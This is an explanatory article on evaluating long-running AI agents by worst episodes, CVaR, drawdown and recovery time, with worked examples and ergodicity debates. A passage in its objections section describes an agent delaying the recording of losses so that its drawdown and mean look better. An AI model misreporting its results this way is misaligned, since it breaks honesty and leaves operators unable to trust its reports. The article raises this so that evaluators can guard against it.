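# Judging autonomous agents by worst episodes, drawdown and recovery time

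## How an agent's losses can be measured

An AI agent is a system that works on a task by taking a series of actions with effects outside the conversation, such as editing files, sending messages, placing orders or moving money. Today it is usually a large language model connected to software tools. Some agents finish within a minute, while others work for days or months with little supervision. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent and bears its losses or answers for them.

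Developers and operators usually compare agents by an average, such as the share of tasks completed or the mean score or profit over many attempts. An average can hide a single attempt that does more damage than the operator can absorb, if nearly all the others go well. It can also hide a near-ruinous loss partway through a year that ends in profit. Money managers have measures for both, including value at risk, expected shortfall and drawdown, and researchers now apply these to AI agents. It is an open question whether operators should judge long-running agents by such measures, either instead of the average or alongside it, and the question is hard to discuss without exact definitions.

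### Episodes, returns and the average

An episode, or run, is one complete execution of an agent from start to end. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), a framework for testing the reliability of language-model agents, an episode ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The return of an episode is the total reward or money that the agent has gained by that point. ("Reward" comes from reinforcement learning, the training of systems by trial and error, and can mean any numerical score.) Mean task reward is the average return over $n$ episodes:

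$$\bar{X} = \frac{X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_n}{n}$$

If every episode scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average score is the success rate, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as the primary metric for agents.

A success rate counts all failures alike. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contrasts a benign timeout with a catastrophic data leak, both of which score 0, and calls for reporting worst-case results alongside the mean. Pass/fail scoring also makes the other measures much less informative. Every agent that has ever failed has a worst-episode score of 0, however much harm the failure did. To study bad outcomes, evaluators need a score that records how severe each failure was.

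### Comparing whole runs

Suppose agent A gains 1 in each of ten episodes, while agent B gains 10 in each of nine episodes and loses 80 in the tenth. B's total is 90 − 80 = 10, so both agents average 1 per episode and would tie in a ranking by mean task reward.

The simplest way to distinguish agents A and B is to compare their lowest episode returns, which are 1 for A and −80 for B. This measure is easy to understand, but it depends on a single episode, and further testing can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

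Other measures look at the tail, meaning the worst share of episodes, such as the worst 5% or 20%. Write that share as $\tau$. Value at risk (VaR) marks where the tail begins. For returns, it is the lowest value $x$ such that at least a share $\tau$ of episodes come out at $x$ or below:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\tau(X) = \min\{x : P(X \le x) \ge \tau\}$$

If $\tau$ = 20% and the ten episodes represent the full range of what each agent does, B's VaR is a gain of 10, because only a tenth of its episodes end at −80 and the threshold falls on the next value up. A's VaR is a gain of 1. VaR ranks B above A because it doesn't measure how far outcomes fall beyond the threshold.

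Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also known as expected shortfall, repairs that. It is the average outcome within the tail. B's worst 20% consists of two episodes, the loss of 80 and one gain of 10, and their mean is −35. A's is 1. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, use a general formula:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(X) = \max_b \left\{ b - \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(b - X,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

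The expectation is the average amount by which returns fall short of a level $b$. For agent B, the best choice of $b$ is 10. One episode in ten falls 90 short of that level, so the average shortfall across all episodes is 9. Dividing 9 by 0.2 gives 45, and subtracting 45 from 10 gives −35.

Many texts use a shorter definition of CVaR, the average of all returns at or below the VaR. As Wang and colleagues note, it matches the general formula when returns vary continuously. But agents' episodes often have tied scores, and the shorter definition can then be badly wrong. All ten of B's episodes lie at or below its VaR of 10, so the shorter definition would put B's CVaR at 1, the plain mean, which hides the disaster. The remedy is to count only as much of a tied group as it takes to fill the tail. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026), whose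 test cases include language-model workflows, gives an example with partial credit in which 4% of runs score 0, 8% score 0.5 and the rest score 1. The worst 10% then contains all the runs that scored 0 and three quarters of those that scored 0.5, so its average is 0.3.

A reported CVaR is close to meaningless without its level $\tau$, because the value can change greatly with the level. CVaR equals the mean at 100% and approaches the worst possible outcome as $\tau$ shrinks towards zero. Agent B's CVaR is −80 at 10%, −35 at 20%, −8 at 50% and 1 at 100%, while A's is 1 at every level.

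Signs and levels also vary between fields. In *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) worked with losses, so a high number is bad. They named the level by the share of outcomes outside the tail, commonly 90%, 95% or 99%, so their "95% CVaR" is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes. In their convention, agent B has an 80% CVaR of +35.

### Looking inside one run

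Suppose two trading accounts each start at 100 and end at 120, but their balances are very different along the way. Their total returns are equal, so no measure computed from total return alone can tell them apart.

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First account | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 |
| Second account | 100 | 140 | 160 | 64 | 90 | 120 |
| Second account's peak so far | 100 | 140 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
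| Second account's drawdown | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 70 | 40 |
| Drawdown as a share of the peak | 0% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 44% | 25% |

Drawdown is the distance of a running total below its highest level so far. If $V_t$ is the total at time $t$ and $M_t$ the highest total up to then, the drawdown is

$$D_t = M_t - V_t, \qquad M_t = \max_{s \le t} V_s$$

and the maximum drawdown of the episode is the largest $D_t$ in it. It can be an amount or a share. Chekhlov, Uryasev and Zabarankin (2003), in *Portfolio Optimization with Drawdown Constraints*, give the example of a portfolio that has fallen from 10 million dollars to 9 million, a drawdown of 1 million or of 10%. The share is the more common form, and Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, report it beside the cumulative return for 21 language models that traded on live market prices:

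$$\mathrm{MDD} = \max_t \frac{M_t - V_t}{M_t}$$

The first account never falls, so its maximum drawdown is zero. For the second it is 96/160, or 60%.

Drawdown is measured from the peak, which the operator may have held only briefly. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, therefore distinguishes it from maximum loss, the furthest the account falls below its starting level. The second account has a maximum drawdown of 96, measured from its peak of 160, but a maximum loss of 36. The drawdown better describes the harm if the operator had come to rely on the 160, and the maximum loss does if not.

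Chekhlov and colleagues observe that clients dismiss fund managers for long drawdowns as well as deep ones, and that few stay with a manager of futures accounts through a drawdown that lasts more than two years, even if it is small. Time to recover is how long a run takes to regain the level it held before a loss. The second account never regains 160, so its time to recover is undefined. *The Temporal Dimension of Risk* (2015) likewise defines the time from peak to recovery only if recovery happens within the period studied.

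Undefined recovery times are awkward to average, and leaving them out would make the agents that never recovered look better than they are. One substitute is the time since the total was last at its peak, which is how *On magnitude, asymptotics and duration of drawdowns for Lévy models* (2015) defines drawdown duration. For the second account, that is three readings when the run ends, and the account still has not recovered. Landolfi's formula for the longest recovery time takes the longest gap between successive record highs. Applied literally to this account, it would give a single reading, because the records at 0, 1 and 2 are one step apart and no later record ends the long gap. A report on recovery times therefore needs a separate count of the runs that ended below their peak.

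### Tail measures and path-dependent measures

Worst episode, VaR and CVaR, as computed above for agents A and B, compare runs using one number for each. Drawdown and time to recover are path-dependent, meaning they depend on the order of gains and losses within a run. Consider an account that starts at 100, gains 10 twice and loses 10 twice. If gains and losses alternate, the largest drawdown is 10. If both gains come first, it is 20. The return is zero either way. Goldberg and Mahmoud (2014), in *Drawdown*, note that for investment funds, drawdown accounts for consecutive losses while expected shortfall (CVaR) does not.

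An agent can therefore look safe on one kind of measure and dangerous on the other. If every run of an agent resembled the second account, it would always return 20 and its CVaR would be 20 at every level, but it would lose 60% of its peak each time. Agent B's −80 could have come from one sudden fall or from a gradual loss that someone might have stopped halfway.

Drawdown can also be combined with tail averages. Goldberg and Mahmoud take the maximum drawdown of each of many paths, average the worst of these, and call the result conditional expected drawdown. For an operator with 100 runs, the 95% version is the mean of the five largest maximum drawdowns. Chekhlov and colleagues instead average the drawdowns at the worst moments of a single path, so their measure needs only one run. In the second account, the worst third of the readings are drawdowns of 96 and 70, which average 83.

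Reinforcement learning has used both CVaR and drawdown for some years. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) applied CVaR to the drawdowns in a system's performance during learning, and separately to the scores of repeated episodes after learning had stopped. In the first measure, "run" means a training run, not an episode of a finished agent. The second measure is the same CVaR used for agents A and B, and *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) applies it to agents that defend computer networks.

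### What an operator has to fix first

Worst episodes, drawdown and recovery time all depend on what counts as a loss. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent by having it run online shops for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan. Its measure of an agent's funds includes money in the bank, money in the sales platform's wallet and sales revenue still in escrow, but not stock. An agent that spends 30,000 yuan on goods it will sell next week therefore shows a fall of 30,000 on the day it pays, so part of any drawdown in this test is ordinary trade. Counting stock at cost would remove that effect, but would also value unsellable goods at the price the agent paid for them.

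The measure also depends on how often someone reads the total. Fan and colleagues read it once each simulated morning at 08:00, after the day's charges and before the agent acts. Reading it more often tends to give a larger drawdown. Goldberg and Mahmoud give the example of the flash crash of May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in one afternoon. The crash doesn't appear in daily data. Keeping only every second reading of the volatile account above (100, 160, 90) lowers its maximum drawdown from 60% to 44%, and keeping only the first and last lowers it to zero. Among the reliability metrics that Chan and colleagues proposed, only the one based on drawdown is biased by how often readings are taken, and they advise against comparing it across experiments that take readings at different frequencies.

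A coding task ends when the agent hands in its work, but a shop or a trading account has no natural last day, so the evaluator has to choose one. Fan and colleagues end their episodes after 365 days, or sooner if the bank balance is negative on ten mornings in a row. Comparisons between agents need episodes of equal length, because a longer run has more chances to contain a deep fall. Landolfi simulated a trading strategy whose expected yearly gain equals its yearly volatility (the typical size of its swings). The strategy's median maximum drawdown was 0.77 times that volatility over one year and 1.37 times over five.

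Papers differ on which "peak" they use to measure a drawdown. Yu and colleagues divide each fall by the highest value reached before it. Fan and colleagues divide the largest fall by the highest value of the whole run, which may come after the fall. If an account drops from 100 to 40 and then climbs to 400, the drawdown is 60% by the first method and 15% by the second.

### Losses that do not fit a money curve

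Drawdown assumes a total that falls with losses and rises with recovery, but much of the damage an agent can do has no such total. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) lists deleting data and disclosing information among the actions that nobody can fully undo. It measures residual loss, which is what remains lost after every available refund, repair or reversal. A cancelled draft order leaves almost none, while a signed long-term contract may leave a great deal.

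When an agent deletes data, the residual loss depends on whether there is a good backup, which the agent's account does not show. With one, the operator loses a few hours to restoration. Without one, the records stay lost even if later profits refill the bank balance. A leak is harder to measure because the operator may not learn of it for months and the harm depends on who holds the copies. Its recovery time is undefined because the information never becomes secret again.

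An operator can put a price on such events, but the measured drawdown then depends mostly on that price. For example, an agent might earn 1,000 a week and, in its third week, send a customer list to a stranger. Its maximum drawdown is zero if only the bank balance is counted. If the operator prices the leak at 500, the week still ends with a gain, and weekly readings show no drawdown. If the price is 50,000, the account needs 49 more weeks to regain its peak.

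Mohammadi and Bindschaedler treat residual loss as a single number when all losses are financial, and as a list of separate quantities when money, data loss, service availability and legal exposure share no common unit. A list has no single peak, because the money can be at a record high on the day the data are lost. The operator can either set a limit for each kind of harm, or choose exchange rates between them and publish those rates with the result.

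## When the average is enough and when it is not

The plain average may be enough once an operator has assigned a numerical value to every kind of harm. If the operator values the harm from a leaked customer list at 50,000 and subtracts that from the run's score, the average already includes leaks in proportion to how often they happen.

This argument comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. A decision-maker lists the possible outcomes of each option, gives each outcome a probability $p_i$ and a utility $u_i$ (a number for how good or bad it is), and picks the option with the highest sum:

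$$\mathrm{EU} = \sum_i p_i\,u_i$$

On one view, the mean is enough as long as each episode's utility reflects how severe its outcome is. Agents A and B tied at a mean of 1 because B's one bad episode counted as a loss of 80. If that loss would in fact force the operator to close, for a total loss of 1,000, the episode should score −1,000 and B's mean drops to −91. On this view, the agents tied only because the bad episode was scored incorrectly.

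Utility need not rise in proportion to money. Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* describes someone who prefers £100 for certain to an even chance of £300, although the gamble is worth £150 on average. Expected utility theory allows this if the first £100 matters more to that person than the next £200. But Thoma observes that designers of artificial agents usually write a function that scores how well the agent has met its goals, and then maximise the expected score. This makes the agent risk neutral towards the score, so it considers a gamble as good as getting the gamble's average score for certain.

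### Pooling many separate losses

Risk neutrality is easier to defend over many choices. Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send its team to one of two accidents. The team will certainly save one person at the first, while at the second it has a 50% chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. Thoma expects many people to prefer the certain rescue, and sees nothing irrational or immoral in that.

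Suppose a designer has to set one rule for a hundred such choices. Always taking the certain rescue saves 100 people. Always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100, so caution in each choice would almost certainly save fewer people overall. A person who faces the choice only once can reasonably prefer the certain rescue, but Thoma concludes that whoever controls many agents should want them to be risk neutral.

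The number of episodes needed before the average is a reliable guide depends on how widely the outcomes vary. In each episode, agent B has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of losing 80. After 100 episodes, the operator can expect to be 100 ahead but has a 30% chance of being behind. That chance is still about 11% after 1,000 episodes and falls to 1% only after about 4,000. An operator who runs B a few dozen times a year can't rely much on its average.

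Thoma's arithmetic also assumes that the choices are independent. If a single coin toss decided all hundred rescues, gambling would still save 150 people on average, but half the time it would save nobody. Agents built on the same model can share a fault, so pooling a thousand of them may reduce risk far less than it would if their failures were independent.

### When a loss ends the run

Pooling works only if the operator stays in business long enough to collect the later gains. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip and the safe route 80.

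A robot that always goes through the crowd has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. Its expected total is about 5,650 points for 100 planned trips and stays below 8,910 for any number. A robot on the safe route passes 8,910 on its 112th trip.

The mean misleads in this example only because the episode is too short. If the evaluator treats the robot's whole working life as one episode, the mean return identifies the better route, because the safe route has the higher average total for any plan of 23 trips or more. An evaluator who scores one trip at a time would miss this advantage. The same applies to an agent that must stop when its money or computing allowance runs out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, point out that such forced termination creates trade-offs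 that change how a rational agent behaves.

### When losses compound

If each result multiplies what is left, the mean is not enough, even over a longer episode. An account that has lost a share $d$ of its value needs a gain of $d/(1-d)$ to recover. That is 11% after a 10% loss, 100% after a 50% loss and 900% after a 90% loss.

The standard illustration is a repeated coin toss. Peters (2019) uses it in *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, and Baumann and colleagues adapt it to reinforcement learning. A player starts with 100 and stakes everything on each toss. Heads adds 50% and tails takes away 40%, so the average gain is 5% a toss and the expected amount after $T$ tosses is $100 \times 1.05^T$. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three of the four are losses. One head and one tail multiply the player's money by 1.5 × 0.6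 = 0.9, so a player who gets equal numbers of each loses about 5% a toss.

Collins (2024), in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*, simulated 10,000 players who each started with $100 and played 100 tosses. They finished with a mean of $22,303 and a median of 52 cents, and 86% of them lost money. The sample mean was well above the exact expected value of about $13,150 because a few very lucky players pulled it up. Longer play makes losses more common. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (2023), every simulated agent had less than it started with after 1,000 tosses.

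A smaller stake turns this into a good bet. A player who risks a quarter of the money on each toss gains 12.5% or loses 10%. After 100 tosses the expected holding is about $346, far below the $13,150 from staking everything, but the median is $186 instead of 52 cents. A ranking by mean return would still place the player who stakes everything above the one who stakes a quarter.

Pooling can also turn the gamble into a good bet. Peters notes that its expected value corresponds to the result for many players who pool and share their winnings. Suppose three agents toss separate coins, then pool their money and split it evenly after each toss. In the long run their joint fund grows by about 1.6% a toss, while each agent alone would lose 5%. If all three depend on the same coin, sharing makes no difference.

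Fixed stakes stop the compounding, but players can still run out of money along the way. Collins also simulated players who won $50 or lost $40 on each toss, whatever they held. After 100 tosses, 87% of them were ahead, and the mean ($602) and median ($600) were nearly equal. But 5,433 of the 10,000 had dropped below zero at some point. If a bank closed overdrawn accounts, more than half of the players would have to stop early, and the final average would include results they never reached.

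### Losses that fall on other people

So far the same party has taken both the gains and the losses. Suppose instead that an agent handles 10,000 claims for an insurer and saves it 20 on each, but wrongly refuses one claimant a treatment worth 100,000. The insurer gains 200,000. After subtracting the claimant's loss, the mean is still +10 per claim, but the claimant gets none of that gain.

A claimant's loss becomes an ordinary pooled loss if the insurer compensates the claimant in full. No payment can fully compensate for a death, and few can for a leaked medical record. Thoma notes a related gap in expected utility theory as designers usually apply it. When harm to one of two people is unavoidable, the theory gives no reason to prefer a fair coin toss to picking the victim. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) treats an agent's attitude to risk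 as one part of aligning it with users, developers and society. These groups may well want different attitudes because they stand to lose different things.

### The dispute over ergodicity

The coin toss is also central to a dispute about economics. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time in one long run equals its average across many parallel runs. Money in the coin toss is not ergodic, because the average across players rises while almost every player goes broke.

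Peters argues that economists have assumed ergodicity without checking, and then used psychology to explain why people refuse such bets. His alternative, ergodicity economics, maximises the rate at which wealth grows over time. For compounding bets, this means maximising the average change in the logarithm of wealth. That average is about −0.05 per toss here, so the player should refuse. For bets with fixed stakes, it means maximising average money.

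Economists replied that expected utility theory already covers this. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) explain in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* that the theory is a way to choose between probability distributions over outcomes and needs no assumption about averages over time. A person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, also turns down the coin toss.

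Doctor and colleagues also give a case in which the growth rate is a bad guide. Someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 each round and leaves less than a cent. The second multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99%, and otherwise by $10^{-200{,}000}$, which is ruin. It ends at $10 million more than 99.9% of the time, and nearly everyone would choose it. But its average growth, in powers of ten, is 0.9999 − 20, or about −19 a round, compared with −3 for the first, so the growth rate favors the process that is certain to wipe the person out. Growth rates describe very long runs, in which the rare disaster eventually happens, but it is very unlikely in three rounds.

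Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two approaches on a standard problem, the share of wealth to hold in a risky asset. If the asset's expected return exceeds the safe rate by $\mu - r$ and its volatility is $\sigma$, the growth rule and a common form of expected utility give

$$\theta_{\text{growth}} = \frac{\mu - r}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \theta_{\text{EU}} = \frac{\mu - r}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

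where $\gamma$ is the investor's own aversion to risk. They agree only at $\gamma = 1$, which is logarithmic utility. With an excess return of 5% and volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts 125% of wealth in the asset, using borrowed money. An investor with $\gamma = 5$ would hold 25%.

Toda argues that ergodicity economics has produced few testable predictions. Collins, who is also critical of the programme's larger claims, describes a 2024 experiment by Skjold and colleagues that did test one. Each participant chose between gambles in two settings, one with fixed stakes and one in which results multiplied. The growth rule predicts a risk aversion of 0 in the fixed setting and 1 in the multiplying one, and the estimates were 0.1 and 1. Collins has doubts about the design but calls this a strong result. However, evidence about how people choose doesn't settle how an operator should choose.

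Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, call ergodicity economics traditional growth optimisation with a new metaphysical justification. Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), including Peters, replied that the critics had misunderstood it. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintained that their criticism remained unanswered. An operator can act before this dispute is resolved, because logarithmic utility and the growth rule both reject staking everything on the coin toss, and neither supports ranking agents by mean money when results compound.

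### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak departs further from the average. In a review of her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, Briggs (2015) describes its target as the view that ideal rationality is risk neutral. To see what Buchak changes, rank the outcomes from worst to best. Expected utility is then the worst utility plus each step up, multiplied by the probability $P_i$ of doing at least that well. Buchak first passes each probability through a function $r$ that expresses the person's attitude to risk:

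$$\mathrm{REU} = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,(u_i - u_{i-1})$$

If $r(p) = p^2$, improvements that are less than certain count for less. Briggs's slides *Risk* also use this example. Agent B's value is −80 + 0.81 × 90 = −7.1, while A's is still 1, so the two no longer tie. CVaR has the same form. For the worst 20%, $r$ is zero up to a probability of 80% and then rises linearly to 1. So $r(0.9)$ is 0.5 and B's value is −35, the CVaR found earlier.

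Putting the caution into the utilities may not be enough, because a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, cited in *On Risk and Rationality* (2014), strongly suggests that curved utility can't fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion. Quiggin (2020), in *Ergodicity economics and rank-dependent utility*, offers a different reason for weighting outcomes by rank, namely that someone who keeps taking small chances of an extreme loss will very probably suffer one.

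The standard objection is that such weights make a person inconsistent. Briggs's slides include two symptoms, paying to change one's mind and avoiding information. The first can occur with $r(p) = p^2$ and utility equal to money. Suppose a coin toss pays 150 on heads, and on tails the agent may take either 100 for certain or an 80% chance of 150. Before the toss, a plan to gamble gives a 90% chance of 150, worth 0.81 × 150 = 121.5 to the agent. A plan to take the 100 is worth 100 + 0.25 × 50 = 112.5. An agent that holds the cautious plan will pay 5 to exchange it for the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the gamble is worth 0.64 × 150 = 96, so the agent pays another 2 to go back to the certain 100. It finishes with 93, when keeping its original plan would have given it 100. If the coin lands heads, it finishes with 145 instead of 150.

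An operator can avoid this trap by fixing the agent's plan in advance and scoring complete runs, without re-weighting the odds at every step. The disagreement with the average also shrinks as the number of choices grows. For a single rescue in Thoma's example, the squared weights favour the certain rescue, valued at 1 life, over the gamble, valued at 0.75. When applied to the total from a hundred rescues, they value the gamble at about 142 lives and the certain option at 100.

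### Objections to drawdown

In all these theories, only outcomes and their probabilities matter. An operator who cares only about the final total has no reason to look at drawdown, and critics can fairly ask why a past peak should count at all. *A nonlinear optimisation model for constructing minimal drawdown portfolios* (2019) treats drawdown as the value of a missed opportunity. For example, an investor whose portfolio fell from 90 to 60 could have sold at 90. This reasoning applies to an AI agent only if the operator could have stopped it and cashed out at the peak value. The operator could not have done so if that value rested on an optimistic valuation of unsold stock.

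A better reply is that a fall can trigger further damage. Goldberg and Mahmoud describe investors who have borrowed to invest, lose their funding after a sharp decline, have to sell at the bottom and miss the recovery. *Effectiveness of Measures of Performance During Speculative Bubbles* (2007) adds that long declines can drive small investors out of the market. In both cases the damage comes from someone acting before the recovery. If nobody will act in that period, the objection stands, and maximum loss from the starting level is the more sensible measure.

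Drawdown alone can also favour an agent that earns less. If one agent takes an account from 100 to 200 and then slips to 150, its maximum drawdown is 25%. An agent that stays at 100 throughout scores better, with a drawdown of zero, but ends with 50 less. Fund managers deal with this by combining drawdown with return. The Calmar ratio, for example, divides the annual return by the maximum drawdown, which gives 2 for the first agent if the episode lasts a year. The ratio is undefined for the second agent because its return and drawdown are both zero. Operators can instead set a limit on drawdown and rank the agents that stay within it by return.

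An agent that does nothing gets a perfect drawdown score. Goldberg and Mahmoud make this a formal requirement, since a portfolio of constant value carries no drawdown risk. CVaR has the same weakness, because an idle agent with a CVaR of zero ranks above every agent whose tail contains losses. An evaluator can correct for this by counting the results of idleness, such as a missed delivery or an unanswered customer, as losses. A shop that pays rent every day and sells nothing, for example, has a drawdown that grows daily. When such losses are hard to quantify, the evaluator can require a minimum return instead.

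The hardest problem is that an agent, or whoever keeps its books, can record losses late. In the account that went from 160 to 64, then to 90 and 120, the bookkeeper could hold back the loss of 96 and set the next two gains against it. The books would then read 160, 160, 160 and 120. The maximum drawdown would fall from 60% to 25%, and the final total would still be correct. Delaying losses until after the last day of the test makes the mean look better as well. Evaluators can reduce both problems by valuing the account themselves, recording a loss when the agent commits to it rather than when the money leaves, and continuing to record losses after the agent stops.

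A strategy can also look smooth without any false entries. Suppose an agent gains 10 in 99% of weeks and loses 2,000 in the other 1%. On average it loses about 10 a week, yet 61% of its 50-week runs will have no drawdown. Only many runs, or knowledge of what the agent is exposed to, would reveal the danger.

### Choosing a measure for a deployment

The right measure depends on who bears the losses, how many separate runs there are, and what happens between a loss and the end of the run.

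| Feature of the deployment | Fitting measure |
|---|---|
| Many independent runs, each loss small beside the operator's funds, and the same party takes gains and losses | Mean, with severity priced into the score |
| Few runs, or rare large losses that may arrive together | CVaR of whole runs at a stated level, beside the mean |
| Each result changes the size of the next stake | Average growth in the logarithm of wealth, with drawdown as a check |
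| A lender, client or manager may step in after a fall | Drawdown and time to recover, with a minimum return |
| A loss could close the operation, or harm people whom no gain repays | A separate limit on that loss, whatever the other scores |

More than one row can apply to an agent, and changing its permissions can change which ones do. For example, mean cost per request is a good measure for an agent that decides thousands of refund requests a day, one at a time, under a payment system that caps each refund at 50. If the operator also lets the agent rewrite the refund policy, one mistake can affect every customer that day. Each day is then a separate run, so there are far fewer runs, and the operator needs to know the CVaR of daily losses. If the business runs on a loan that the bank can recall when cash falls too far, drawdown matters as well.

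## The mathematics of CVaR and drawdown over time

CVaR works well for combining the risks of several agents. But when an operator has to make decisions partway through a run that lasts months, CVaR can favour the opposite of the choice it favoured at the start, even if nothing unexpected has happened. A fixed drawdown limit avoids such reversals. However, maximum drawdown grows with the length of a run, and the usual way of controlling it requires knowing how much an agent can lose in a single step.

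### Adding up the risks of several agents

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a risk measure should have, and called a measure with all four "coherent". Write $\rho(X)$ for the risk of a result $X$, with higher numbers for greater risk. The properties are:

- If $X$ never turns out worse than $Y$, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ (monotonicity).
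- A certain extra gain of $k$ lowers the risk by $k$, so $\rho(X + k) = \rho(X) - k$ (translation invariance).
- Doubling every gain and loss doubles the risk, and likewise for any other positive multiple (homogeneity).
- Two results together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks, so $\rho(X + Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$ (subadditivity).

VaR lacks the last property. Suppose each of two agents has a 4% chance of losing 100 in a run and otherwise breaks even. Each agent's VaR at the 5% level is zero, because its chance of loss is below 5%. If the agents fail independently, the chance that at least one of them loses is $1 - 0.96^2$, or 7.84%, so the VaR of the pair is 100, even though the separate VaRs add up to zero. Someone could also evade a VaR limit by dividing a risk among agents until each agent's chance of loss fell below the threshold.

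CVaR doesn't have this gap. In the worst 5% of each agent's runs, four fifths lose 100, so the average loss is 80. For the pair, the average is 103 if they fail independently and 160, the sum of the separate figures, if they always fail together. An operator can therefore add up the CVaRs of many agents to get an upper limit on their combined CVaR without knowing how their failures are linked, which is useful when all of them depend on the same model. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) lists coherence among the advantages of CVaR.

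### CVaR as a minimisation problem

The general formula for CVaR given earlier used returns. For losses $L$, where a higher number is worse, it becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L) = \min_s \left\{ s + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(L - s,\, 0)\big] \right\}$$

The expectation is the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold $s$. Raising $s$ slightly adds the same amount to the first term, but it also reduces the excess on every run that loses more than $s$. The reduction is larger as long as more than a share $\tau$ of runs lose more than $s$. The minimum is at the value of $s$ where that share falls to $\tau$, and this value is the VaR. One calculation therefore gives both VaR and CVaR, as Rockafellar and Uryasev pointed out when they introduced the method.

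For a portfolio with a finite list of scenarios, the loss in each scenario is a weighted sum of the holdings, so minimising CVaR is a linear programme, a type of problem that computers can solve at very large scale. An agent's losses seldom depend on its decisions this simply. But the formula is still useful for agents, because once $s$ is fixed, all that remains is the expected value of an excess, and the standard methods for planning a series of decisions work with expected values.

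### How a plan can reverse itself

Suppose a run has a 40% chance of ending at once with a loss of 10. Otherwise the agent must choose between a certain loss of 4 and a gamble with a 1/6 chance of losing 9 and a 5/6 chance of losing nothing. The operator judges both plans by the average loss in the worst half of runs.

| When the operator calculates CVaR | Certain loss of 4 | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
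| At the start of the run | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| When the agent reaches the choice | 4 | 3 |

The certain loss is better when judged from the start, but the gamble is better once the agent reaches the choice. Out of 100 runs, 40 end at once and lose 10 each. If the agent plans to gamble, the worst 50 runs are those 40 and the ten that lose 9, so their average loss is (400 + 90)/50 = 9.8. If it plans to take the certain loss instead, the other ten lose 4 each and the average is 8.8.

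Sixty runs reach the choice, so the worst half is now 30 runs. If the agent gambles in all 60, ten of those 30 lose 9 and the other 20 lose nothing, so the average loss is 3. The second calculation penalizes the gamble less because it averages the same ten losses over more runs.

Researchers call this time inconsistency. In *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, Bäuerle and Ott mention one definition, by the mathematician Alexander Shapiro, under which a consistent policy (a rule for choosing actions) doesn't depend on events that can no longer happen. The original plan fails this test, since the agent accepts a sure loss of 4 partly because of an early failure that it has already escaped. An operator with 100 runs in progress still has reason to keep to the plan, because 40 or so of them really have failed and it has taken those losses. The plan is much harder to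 justify for a single run. In either case, the operator should decide beforehand, because an agent that recalculates on arrival will gamble, and its CVaR measured from the start will be 9.8 instead of the planned 8.8.

CVaR also leaves out avoidable costs outside the tail. In another of Bäuerle and Ott's examples, half of the runs incur an unavoidable cost of 0.4 after discounting. In the other half, the agent can incur either no cost or a cost of 0.2. The average cost of the worst half is 0.4 either way, so both plans count as optimal. Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2014), in *Algorithms for CVaR Optimization in MDPs*, instead minimise the mean cost subject to a limit on CVaR, so avoidable costs on good runs also count against a plan.

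### Carrying the losses so far

Bäuerle and Ott work with Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step choice, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. To keep the agent to its original plan, they add one more piece of information to the state, the threshold $s$ from the CVaR formula minus the costs already incurred. If a step costs $c$ and there is no discounting, the threshold becomes $s - c$. Wang and colleagues, who work with rewards, describe the corresponding quantity as the remaining budget.

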